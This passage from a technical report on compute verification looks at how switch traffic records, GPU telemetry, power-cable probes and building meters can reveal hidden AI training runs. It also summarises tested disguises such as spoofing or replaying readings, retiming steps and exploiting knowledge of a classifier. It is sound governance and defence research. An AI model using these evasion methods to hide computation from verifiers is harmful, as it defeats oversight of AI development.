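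The cap is also too low for some legitimate work. By the study's estimate, a 72-chip unit serving DeepSeek-R1 at full speed needs 1.4 MB/s, which exceeds the cap, and sends about 5 GB an hour, enough to set off the alarm. An image service with twice as many requests as the one tested could also exceed the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their thresholds suit only their own models and machines, and would let an operator negotiate a higher limit.

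A cap of 100 MB/s for the 72-chip unit would leave plenty of room for its replies. Ordinary training uses about 2,700 times that much traffic, but low-communication training averages only about five times as much, so the safety margin against it depends heavily on where the verifier sets the cap.

The rule would also slow down model loading. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up about 1.34 TB at two bytes each, so copying them onto a serving unit at 1 MB/s would take as long as sending one full gradient. The rule needs an exception for loading, perhaps through a server that a verifier trusts to check the weights first. Unlike gradients, which travel both ways, weights travel in only one direction when a model loads.

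Reinforcement learning makes that exception harder to write. When Cursor trained its coding model, inference clusters received a few gigabytes of changed weights at every training step. Two or three such updates in an hour would set off the 2 GB alarm, so the proposed threshold might expose an inference site that takes part in training. But an operator who regularly improves a deployed model also has reason to send out new weights, and an exception that allows this might also allow Cursor's traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave reinforcement learning for later work. They also leave open the case of LoRA, which trains only a small added set of weights and so has fewer gradients to exchange.

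The prototype's developers call it "trivially spoofable". The operator runs the monitoring program on its own machines and can change what the program reports. In a cloud, the provider could avoid this weakness by measuring a tenant's traffic at switches that the tenant does not control. The prototype also misses some channels, since it covers only the main network card and the links inside each machine.

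### Serving large models on fast links

In the July 2026 test, Llama 2 70B ran on one machine, so the text service did not need to send the model's intermediate results across the network. Frontier models are larger, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that operators often spread inference over dozens of GPUs in many machines. Two common ways of doing this can generate heavy traffic.

Some operators read prompts on one set of machines and write replies on another. While reading a prompt, a model builds a cache of intermediate results for each token, which it needs again to write the reply, so the cache has to cross the network. DeepSeek-R1 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 70 KB per token, compared with two bytes for the token itself. If a 72-chip unit read 720,000 prompt tokens a second, it would send about 50 GB/s of cache, nearly a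 fifth of the traffic in the training example.

Operators can also spread a model's experts over many chips. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to eight experts in 58 of its layers. Each expert receives a list of 7,168 numbers and returns a list of the same size. If all eight experts sit on other chips, each token causes about 13 MB of traffic. At 1,000 tokens per second per chip, a 72-chip unit would move about 950 GB/s between its chips, more than three times the gradient traffic in the training example.

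These are upper estimates calculated from the model's design, not measured rates. Chips seldom run at full speed, operators can compress what they send, and some experts will already be on the chip that uses them. Many prompts repeat text the model has already processed, so an operator can reuse the stored cache. But even a tenth of either estimate would be thousands of times the 1 MB/s cap.

Practice has shifted since Alibaba put inference on the frontend network in 2024. Meta (2026), announcing a new protocol for moving data between GPUs, states that serving frontier models, like training them, depends on fast networks. Heavy backend traffic is therefore no longer enough to identify a training run, and an alarm that counted only bytes per machine would also flag some ordinary inference.

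Training traffic still differs from inference traffic in its reach, direction and timing. During inference, traffic between a model's experts stays within the dozens or low hundreds of chips that serve one copy of the model. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that eight copies of a model with a trillion weights would fit in a handful of racks, while its training example uses 8,000. Caches move mostly in one direction, from the machines that read prompts to the machines that write responses, whenever requests arrive. In training, gradient synchronisation links every copy in the run, in both directions and at the same moment, for weeks.

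A verifier should therefore draw the boundary around a whole serving unit, including the machines that read prompts and those that write replies, and measure the traffic that crosses it. Chips inside the boundary can exchange any amount of data, but little needs to cross it except prompts, replies and occasional new weights. Operators who share stored caches among many units would need a wider boundary or a higher traffic limit, and either would make it easier to hide a training run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not account for caching.

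The gap may also narrow because network capacity is growing more slowly than computing power. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) puts the growth of a GPU's computing speed at about 48% a year and that of network capacity at 25% to 32%, so the bandwidth available for each operation falls by about 11% to 16% a year. This gives even developers with nothing to hide a growing incentive to train with less communication, which would also make training harder to recognise.

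### What the provider's switches record

A switch has to read the address on each packet to forward it. Slides presented in 2024 to IEEE, an engineering standards body, explain that a switch identifies a flow by its source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol. An operator who counts the bytes in each flow learns which machines exchange data and how much.

Meta used such counts to steer traffic. One of its systems combined the speed of each flow with the job scheduler's record of which machines worked on which job, then calculated new routes about every 30 seconds. The same combination would help find a hidden run, because it shows how much traffic each job causes and how many machines it uses. A cloud provider does not schedule its tenants' jobs, but its rental records show which customer holds which machines.

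Meta ran this system mainly in clusters that trained models for ranking content. Gangidi and colleagues write that they left it out of the largest clusters because it would have required too much extra computation and software. A provider that wanted such records for a frontier-scale cluster would have to accept some overhead, though it could take readings far less often than a system that steers traffic. A month of hourly totals would be enough to show that thousands of machines were working together.

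Readings taken every 30 seconds do not show the rhythm of training, because several 10-second steps fall between two readings. The averaged traffic looks flat, as in the Azure test, where rapid bursts appeared as a steady 2 GB/s. Shorter intervals show the rhythm, as in Alibaba's published recording of eight network cards, which has regular peaks of up to 400 Gbps over about two minutes. A provider could therefore use infrequent readings to find large groups of machines that exchange heavy traffic, then take more frequent readings from the few groups it cannot explain.

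Encryption does not remove these signs. It makes the gradient values unreadable, but 1.34 TB of gradients still takes up at least 1.34 TB when encrypted, and the timing, direction and machine addresses of the traffic remain visible. Stronger forms of encryption can hide the ports and merge several flows into one, which makes it harder to tell apart two jobs on the same machines, but the provider can still count the traffic between machines. A tenant could add meaningless traffic to blur the rhythm, but this would use bandwidth that the training run needs and make the machines look busier.

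The switches do not record traffic that stays inside a machine. A job on eight or fewer GPUs in one of Meta's machines causes no backend traffic, and the same is true of larger jobs that fit inside a rack whose 72 chips are joined by their own fast links. A frontier run needs hundreds of such racks, so its gradients have to cross the switches.

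## Chip telemetry and supply current

The switches don't record traffic inside a machine, but the accelerators there measure their own power, temperature and activity, which differ between training and inference. Between June and November 2026, three studies tested how reliably an observer could recognise training from these readings or from the current in a chip's power cable.

### Readings that do not slow the job

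Nvidia supplies a software library called NVML, which Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* describes as a tool for monitoring and managing its GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of its readings, which every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides:

- the share of time in which the chip was computing
- the share of time in which its memory was being read or written
- the amount of memory in use
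- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speed of the processor
- the clock speed of the memory
- data sent over the link to the rest of the machine
- data received over that link

Polling all nine once a second does not measurably slow the job, and none of them contains code, weights or training data.

GPU utilisation is a coarse measure. Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t Struct Reference* (2025) defines it as the share of the last sample period, at most one second, in which at least one program was running on the chip. A chip can therefore show 100% whether it is doing very little or working at full capacity.

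Administrators can get finer readings with little slowdown. Nvidia's *Profiling* lists counters for how busy the tensor cores are (the circuits that multiply large tables of numbers), how busy the memory is, and how many bytes cross NVLink, the fast connection between chips in one machine. NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the provider's switches, so it can't be measured there. The counters are read once a second by default and at most ten times a second. On H100s and newer chips, NVML offers similar figures from counters that run continuously, so short bursts are not lost between samples. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) found no interference between this method and other profiling tools.

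More detailed profilers exist, but they slow jobs too much for a provider to run them all the time. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of one monitoring proposal that uses such a profiler at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long.

Providers that already collect the low-overhead readings may collect them too rarely. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit for running clusters, gives a default interval of 10 seconds. That yields three readings in half a minute, while Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had thirty over the same length of time.

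### How training changes the readings

Training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a physical limit on disguise, since a developer can move the energy use around or train less, but cannot remove it. The argument is sound for a given number of tokens, but someone who sees only a chip's power reading does not know how many tokens it has processed. A busy inference chip can draw as much power as a training chip.

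A snapshot of a chip's activity is not enough to identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training workload configurations on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte read from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range typical of training. Prompt processing was especially hard to distinguish from training because both keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Generating a reply is easier to recognise because memory speed limits it.

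The remaining differences are mostly in timing. Memory use and power rise and fall with each training step. Gargiulo and Kulp explain that memory speed probably limits the weight update, which makes the chip's electrical activity briefly quieter. This dip recurs at every update and does not occur in inference.

Chips that train together reach their power peaks together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of power capacity unused at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference. Whole-building meters pick up the same effect, mixed with the building's other power use.

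### A classifier for routine readings

Rahman and Tajdari collected NVML readings from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop GPU to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Almost half of the training runs were disguised.

The researchers cut the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, variation and repeating patterns. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each window as training or not, with 98.2% accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9% of the training windows and misclassified 3.06% of the others as training. When the researchers left one chip model out of the classifier's examples and then tested the classifier on that chip, accuracy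 was still at least 99.4%. But a classifier trained on data from only one consumer GPU often did worse than chance on data-centre chips.

Over five rounds, the researchers alternated between devising new ways to hide training and adding examples of them to the classifier's data. The table groups the 20 families of disguise by general class. The last column is closest to a real investigation, because the classifier was trained on other disguises but not the one it was tested on.

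| Class of disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected by a classifier that had seen other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip appears | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating other work | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Making training look like inference | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading disguised training over several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
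| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | not tested | 43% and 87% |

Disguises that fooled the first classifier mostly failed once it had trained on examples of other disguises. After seeing examples of a particular disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A provider that trained a classifier only on ordinary jobs would therefore be highly vulnerable to disguised ones.

Disguised training was easier to detect on several chips than on one, because the chips had to exchange data and the classifier had learned to recognise that exchange. This result matters most for a frontier run, but the largest test used eight chips in a single machine, and the largest model trained had 70 billion weights. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many machines to remain distinctive because of its communication, but they did not test this.

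The 43% figure is for a disguise built around LoRA, and the 87% figure is for training all the weights. LoRA changes so little of a model that it is a poor way to create a new frontier one, so the low rate is more worrying for a rule against secretly adapting a finished model. In both tests, whoever ran the training knew how the classifier worked, so a provider would have good reason to keep its classifier secret.

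Some disguises could be detected from power use outside the GPU. For 49 workloads, the researchers measured the whole computer's power with a smart plug. The computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported during ordinary AI and scientific jobs, and 180 to 230 watts more during four of the disguises because they kept the CPU busy. NVML does not measure that extra power, but a meter on the machine or rack does.

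### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp took readings from outside an Nvidia H200 by clamping a coil around the cable that supplies most of its power. Changes in the current produce a changing magnetic field, which the coil converts into a signal. They recorded this signal 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time.

They made 930 recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 open models of 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier, also a random forest, sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been 55% accurate. Accuracy stayed between 92% and 97% when the researchers discarded most of the samples, keeping as few as about 38,000 a second. A verifier could therefore use simpler equipment and collect less data. Collecting less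 data also matters for privacy, since other researchers have recovered the structure and weights of models from physical signals of this kind.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four classes of disguise in a further 680 recordings. On four of the models, they also measured how much each disguise slowed training compared with ordinary training of all the weights.

| Class of disguise | Detected without examples of disguises | Detected with examples of the other three | Training speed lost |
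|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

Adding a rule that looks for the dip in current during a weight update raised detection of the LoRA disguise to 98–100%. The researchers tuned the rule to cause no false alarms on their own undisguised recordings, but it caused a few when they tuned it on some recordings and tested it on others.

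A developer who lost 28% to 56% of training speed would need 1.4 to 2.3 times as many chips to finish a frontier run on schedule, which would make the run easier to find by other means. The Grok 4-sized run would grow from 165,000 H100s to between 230,000 and 375,000, or from 32% of the Stargate Abilene site to between 45% and 74%. These losses come from one chip and fairly small models, so they are only a rough guide to a large cluster. They could be higher there, since in conventional training a delay on one group of chips holds up all the others.

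Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that their faster readings make it harder to disguise a workload than NVML readings do. The two studies' LoRA results do not show whether this is true, because Rahman and Tajdari's disguise relied on knowledge of the classifier. The inference recordings also covered only the reading of prompts, not the writing of replies, and all the recordings came from a single chip.

### Comparing current with declared work

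The designers of a classifier that looks for training have to anticipate how someone might disguise it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of training. The operator must declare what a chip is running, and the method looks for anything else. The test again used a coil on the power cable of an H200.

1. The verifier records the current while the chip does the declared work. In the test, this was a small language model writing replies, reading prompts or standing idle.
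2. A model learns from five-second windows of these recordings and gives each new window a score for how unusual it is.
3. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold, at a level that 5% of their windows exceed.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The method flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training hidden in five different ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson inserted into declared inference. The episodes lasted five seconds to four minutes, and the typical delay before an alarm was three seconds.

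The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. The monitor was tested for only 28 minutes while the model was writing replies. It raised no false alarms in that time, but the test was too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

The weak point is the set of reference recordings. If the verifier forgot to record a declared activity, the error was obvious. Without recordings of idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Contamination was harder to notice, because if training was running while the verifier made the recordings, the monitor treated training as normal.

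Kimpson's threshold came from 340 windows, about 28 minutes of recording. Adding only 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, brought training to 5% of the set. Because the threshold was the score that 5% of windows exceed, it rose to the scores of training itself. The monitor then missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work and raised no more alarms on declared work than before.

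Testing the monitor with ordinary training would not have exposed this, because it still flagged over 99.6% of that training. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the reference recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. They should also record references over several days, because a monitor using references from a few minutes of one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

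Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers from the pair's published recordings and tested them on new recordings of training that ran alongside inference on one chip. The version that had learned from disguises caught all three such runs, but it also labelled every window of declared prompt reading as training. The version without disguises wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt reading but missed one of the three runs entirely. The rebuilt classifiers were less accurate than the originals (91% against 97% on the original data), which may explain some of these errors. Even so, a high score on one set of recordings is weak evidence that a classifier will work on another operator's jobs.

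*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tests the reverse approach, using a detection model trained only on power readings taken while Llama models were being trained. The detection model recognised the training of Qwen, a different family of language models, and distinguished it from inference and from the training of an image classifier. This test also used one GPU.

Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. An operator that serves many models would have to declare and record every kind of work those models do, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a long list.

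### From flagged chips to a hidden run

If a provider applied Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to 100,000 chips doing work other than training, even a small error rate would produce many false flags.

100,000 × 0.0306 = 3,060 false flags

The rate applies to every 30-second window, so the provider would get about 3,060 false flags every 30 seconds, an average of 88 per chip per day. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours would scale to about 270,000 a day across 100,000 chips, although one alarm is far too few to establish a rate.

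Nobody can investigate flags one by one at that volume, so the provider has to combine them by job. If the errors were independent, an innocent job on 1,000 chips would have about 31 chips flagged at any moment, and a training job of the same size would have about 989. A rule that reported only jobs with more than half their chips flagged would then almost never misclassify either one.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because chips in one job do similar work. A classifier that mistakes one of them for training may well mistake them all. Kimpson's experience with prompt reading is an example. A service that reads long prompts on 1,000 chips could have nearly all of them flagged as training for weeks, and monitoring more chips or monitoring for longer would not correct the mistake. The provider would need another kind of evidence, such as traffic records that show whether the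 chips exchange gradients.

Frontier runs are easier to detect because they use so many chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 33,000 H100s would produce about 32,600 correct flags, over ten times the 3,060 false ones. A secret experiment on 1,000 chips would produce 989 correct flags, which could be lost among the false ones.

Lawful training is a bigger problem than false alarms. If 30,000 of a provider's 100,000 chips are openly training models, the classifier will correctly flag about 29,700 of them and wrongly flag about 2,100 of the other 70,000. About 93% of the flags will be correct, but none will point to a hidden run. In a cloud, a flag means only that a chip is probably training something. It becomes useful when it contradicts other information, for example if a customer has described a 30,000-chip job as a chatbot service, or if a job large enough to require reporting has not been reported.

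Kimpson's alarm, by contrast, signals that a chip is doing something other than its declared work. In the tests, scientific and other non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, and hidden training scored no higher than that work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent cause. The method suits an inspector who has a list of a data centre's declared work. Cloud customers do not normally give their provider such a list, so the provider would have nothing to compare the current with.

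Flags can also understate the size of a run that uses reinforcement learning, because a classifier would correctly label the chips that generate attempts as doing inference. None of the three studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. If half of a run's computation went to generating attempts, an investigator who counted only the flagged chips might conclude that the run was well below a reporting threshold it had passed.

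### Who can falsify the readings

The results for NVML readings assume that nobody has altered the readings. An ordinary cloud tenant can change what the provider sees only by changing the training job. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) notes that public clouds restrict tenants' access to hardware readings because attackers can use them to infer what other customers are doing.

Some customers rent whole machines and administer them themselves. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. A provider that offers such rentals would do better to rely on measurements the customer cannot tamper with, such as traffic at the switches and power at the rack.

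Gargiulo and Kulp warn that a fleet's owner could record the readings from a permitted job and replay them while a hidden job runs, and improving the classifier would not help. Unless the chips protect their readings, an outside verifier needs to take its own measurements.

Monfared and colleagues studied a measurement that does not require trusting the machine or the chip. The verifier sends the chip a fresh computing puzzle at intervals and times the answer. The answer arrives late if the chip is busy with other work or if slower hardware elsewhere computes it. This could reveal that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but not whether it is training. The puzzles use power and compete with legitimate jobs. The researchers present the method as a rough indicator rather than proof.

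Readings from the verifier's own current probe are harder to fake, because the operator would have to change the chip's real power use. The verifier needs physical access to the hardware and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, probably a continuous presence on site. Neither they nor Kimpson tried one probe on several chips at once. If every chip needed its own, monitoring a 165,000-chip run would take 165,000 probes, and the verifier would not know in advance which part of the fleet to equip.

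## Power draw in a building that runs mixed work

A verifier can hardly attach a probe to each of 165,000 chips, but one meter on a building's electricity supply covers thousands of them. The meter gives only the total draw, which includes chatbots, experiments, other customers' jobs and cooling as well as any training run. Whether these other loads hide a training run depends mainly on timing.

### How the swings add up

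In conventional training, all the chips draw close to full power while they calculate, and their power drops together when they exchange gradients. *EasyRider* (2026), which presents a power supply for training racks, reports that an H100's power drops by about 80% within milliseconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models a whole training site using published measurements. In that model, the site's power drops by about 30%, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second.

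The swings of synchronised chips add in full, while those of unrelated chips partly cancel because they happen at different moments. If each of N chips swings by an amount a:

- N synchronised chips swing by N × a
- N unrelated chips fluctuate by about √N × a

For 10,000 chips that each swing by 300 watts, the first figure is 3 megawatts (MW) and the second is 30 kilowatts.

Inference falls between these extremes, because the chips that serve one copy of a model work together and many users are active at the same hours. In *From Servers to Sites*, Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026) simulated inference sites from measurements of individual servers. Power varied by 58.3% of its average for one server and by 12.7% for a site. About 21 fully independent servers would produce that reduction, and a site has far more, so their loads must have been partly linked. However, daily changes in demand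 are far slower than a once-a-second rhythm, so a detector can separate the two.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips in five buildings of about 30 MW each, or about 16,600 chips per building if they are split evenly. If half the chips in one building train a model and each chip's power draw swings by 360 watts, or 30% of its maximum, their combined draw swings by 3 MW. If the other half do inference in groups of 72 chips, with equally large swings that are synchronised within each group but not between groups, their combined draw fluctuates by about 0.28 MW, less than a tenth of the training run's swing.

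### Following a drifting rhythm

The rhythm of a real run is not perfectly steady, because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow such a rhythm as it drifts.

1. The detector divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
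2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, relative to the median for that frame.
3. It finds the path through the frames that stays on the strongest fluctuations, with a penalty for every change of frequency.
4. It raises an alarm if the path's average score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

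Inference can cause large fluctuations too, but they are spread over many frequencies, so no single path keeps a high score.

The researchers tested the detector only on simulated power readings. In the standard test, one training run accounted for 90% of the building's AI load, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs (fine-tuning adapts an existing model) made up the rest. The comparison building ran the same small jobs, with inference in place of the large run. The detector found at least 96% of the training runs within five minutes, however much their rhythm drifted. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency found 98% of steady runs, but only 59% of those with slight drift and 23% of those with more.

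The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cancels most of a once-a-second rise and fall, and detection dropped to 32%. Taking only one reading a second had nearly the same effect. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast changes. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4.

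Kimpson and colleagues also reduced the main run to 20% of the load, and the detector still found every run. Smaller training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest, so the result does not show how the detector would perform if inference filled the other 80%. In the main comparison, though, the researchers made the simulated inference deliberately difficult by modelling it as one large service whose fluctuations do not cancel. A building full of separate services should have a steadier power draw.

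### Disguising the rhythm

The same study tested 46 settings across eight disguises. The detector found at least 95% of runs in 43 of those settings. The table gives the detector's worst results for each general class of disguise.

| Class of disguise | Lowest detection rate in five minutes | Cost to the operator at that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the timing of steps | 76% | 159% more running time |
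| Moving the rhythm within the search band | 100% | not measured |
| Reshaping the rise and fall | 100% | not measured for every method |
| Mixing the run with other jobs | 100% | not measured |
| Varying the work per step, first form | 45% | 267% more computation |
| Varying the work per step, second form | 27% | 93% more computation |

The last two disguises do not slow the chips, but the model learns less from each calculation. The researchers measured the extra computation this requires by training a small language model with 30 million weights until it reached the same loss as an undisguised run. Adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the extra computation for the second form from 93% to 81%. At 93%, the Grok 4-sized run would need about 318,000 H100s for 100 days instead of 165,000, or 62% of the Stargate Abilene site instead of 32%. It is unclear whether the percentage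 of extra computation would be as high for a frontier model.

A frontier run lasts months, so a verifier has many chances to detect it. But a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run every five minutes, would produce about three false alarms a day at each meter. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a test that accumulates evidence from successive recordings and limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% over the whole monitoring period. The test took at most six hours to detect every run that used the first form of the disguise. For the second form, it detected 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day.

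Of the 200 simulated runs, 26 (13%) went undetected for the whole day. For 25 of those, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would not have flagged them even after months. Whether a run was detected depended largely on its rhythm, and the hardest runs to detect had about 0.9 to 1.3 cycles a second.

### Simulated data and real buildings

The detection rates for a whole building all come from a simulation, though Kimpson measured the current of a real chip in a separate study. The simulation uses Ko and Zhu's training model, which broadly agreed with public power recordings and the experience of data-centre engineers. Ko and Zhu could not test it more precisely because operators keep measurements of whole facilities secret. The inference part of the simulation has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves and did not check it against measured power.

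Power swings in some frontier runs may be too slow for the detector, which covers cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large jobs on Nvidia H100 systems, in which the swings repeated at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. The detector would miss the main rhythm of a run with 10-second steps, even if the developer had not tried to hide it. A verifier could search for slower cycles by using longer frames, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. They also excluded training that does not synchronise at every step.

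Work other than training can have a similar rhythm. The researchers simulated five loads that did not train a model, including a repetitive scientific program, a power controller that switched up and down, and inference with requests arriving in regular waves. They gave three classifiers a wider set of measurements than the detector uses, and each classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of every load as training. A power meter can therefore show that a building has a training-like rhythm, but not that anyone is training a model.

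Periodic inference is the most likely of these false alarms in a commercial fleet. Servers that only read prompts can develop a regular cycle when constantly busy, as can servers working through a large batch of stored requests overnight. In the simulation, all the inference load rose and fell together. If thousands of servers each followed their own cycle, the swings would mostly cancel, so a false alarm is most likely when one scheduler sends work to many servers at the same moments. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each building's known harmless cycles, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. But an operator who knew the list could shift a training run's cycle to a frequency on it, so traffic records would be a better check.

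Power smoothing causes the opposite problem, because it can hide training from the detector. Data-centre operators have good reason to flatten training's power swings, which strain the electricity supply. The *EasyRider* design spreads a sudden 80% drop in a rack's power over tens of seconds, too slowly for the detector to see a once-a-second cycle. Ardestani and colleagues report that software smoothing removed the pulses of training at Meta's site. A verifier would have to allow for smoothing even at a site whose operator had nothing to hide.

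If a battery or similar store smooths the load, the verifier can place a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Stores inside the racks would require many more meters, since Meta's site has about 2,300 racks of GB200 chips and 60 main switchboards. Smoothing software is harder to get around because it flattens the chips' own power draw, so a meter closer to them may show the same flat load.

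### A small share of the fleet can fill a building

How well this method works depends on the run's share of the load behind a single meter. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken only 1.4% of the computing power Meta owned at the end of 2025. But it needs roughly 13,000 GB200s for 100 days, which would take up 79% of one building at the site that Ardestani and colleagues describe. If a company with ten such buildings gave 10% of its chips to a run, the run could take up one entire building.

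An operator could also spread the run evenly over the site's five buildings, so that it used about 16% of the chips behind each building's meter, which is below the smallest share in the simulation. Adding the readings from all five meters could make the run easier to detect, because its power draw would rise and fall in every building at once, while fluctuations from unrelated work would partly cancel out. In the earlier one-building example, a run on about 6% of the chips would cause a power swing as large as the combined fluctuation of the inference groups. That suggests the detector might work at shares below 20%, but the calculation assumes that the groups are independent, and nobody has tested shares that small.

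Other training probably hides a run better than inference does. Kimpson and colleagues' detector tracks only the strongest rhythm in the power draw, so it could follow a large declared run and miss a smaller hidden one with a different rhythm. Even if the verifier found both rhythms, the power reading would not show which job caused which. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the detector would also react to permitted fine-tuning or small training runs. It therefore suits a building that the operator has declared to be inference-only. In an ordinary cloud building, lawful training would set it off, as it does the classifiers that read chip telemetry.

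### How much computation ran

To enforce a FLOP threshold, a verifier also has to know how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a verifier can work this out from the total energy a chip uses.

total energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The building's meter measures only total electricity use. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, where the chip stores them and the chip's voltage. Measurements on an Nvidia A100 ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on the values that used the most energy, a 25-fold difference. The same meter reading can therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

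An operator can run declared work with less energy than the verifier has to allow for and use the spare energy for hidden computation. The researchers calculated how much hidden work would be consistent with the power reading, expressed as a fraction of the operations the chip could perform at full speed in the declared number format. Each row of the table keeps the checks and assumptions from the rows above it.

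| What the verifier can rely on besides the power reading | Hidden computation it cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by repeating it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two measured language-model tasks | 0.071 |
| The overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

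The worst case can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast as the declared 16-bit work. A hidden frontier run would probably use 16-bit arithmetic, and that change alone lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66. The worst case also assumes that all the uncertain quantities favour the operator at once, which may be impossible. In a test on an A100, the researchers hid 0.41 of the chip's declared capacity without exceeding the energy limit they had set from honest runs.

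The reduction to 0.34 depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage and energy use. No existing method can reliably give an outside verifier this information, and without it the limit stays at about 1. The lower figures also depend on assumptions about what the operator would choose to hide.

Even the lowest figure, 5.9%, would be enough for a frontier run at a very large site. The 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could complete about 9.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at full speed, and 5.9% of that is 5.6 × 10²⁶, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s and did not derive a limit for whole buildings.

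Power readings show the kind of work in a building better than the amount. Training can be recognized by the timing of its power swings, and in the tests an operator could hide that timing only by giving up speed or learning efficiency. The amount of work has to be estimated from total energy, and the operator can change the energy used per operation without slowing the hidden work. The size of a training swing gives a minimum number of chips, but not the number of FLOP they completed. For example, a 3 MW swing needs at least 2,500 chips if each draws no more than 1.2 kW.

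## Job duration and the records a run leaves in the provider's systems

The provider's business records show which machines a customer held and for how many hours, so they indicate the amount of computation better than a power meter does. A large job adds to these records at every stage, from the first request for capacity to the last invoice.

### How long frontier runs last

Epoch AI lists training times for notable models. The language models in this table were among the largest of their time.

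| Model | Published | FLOP | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 38 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

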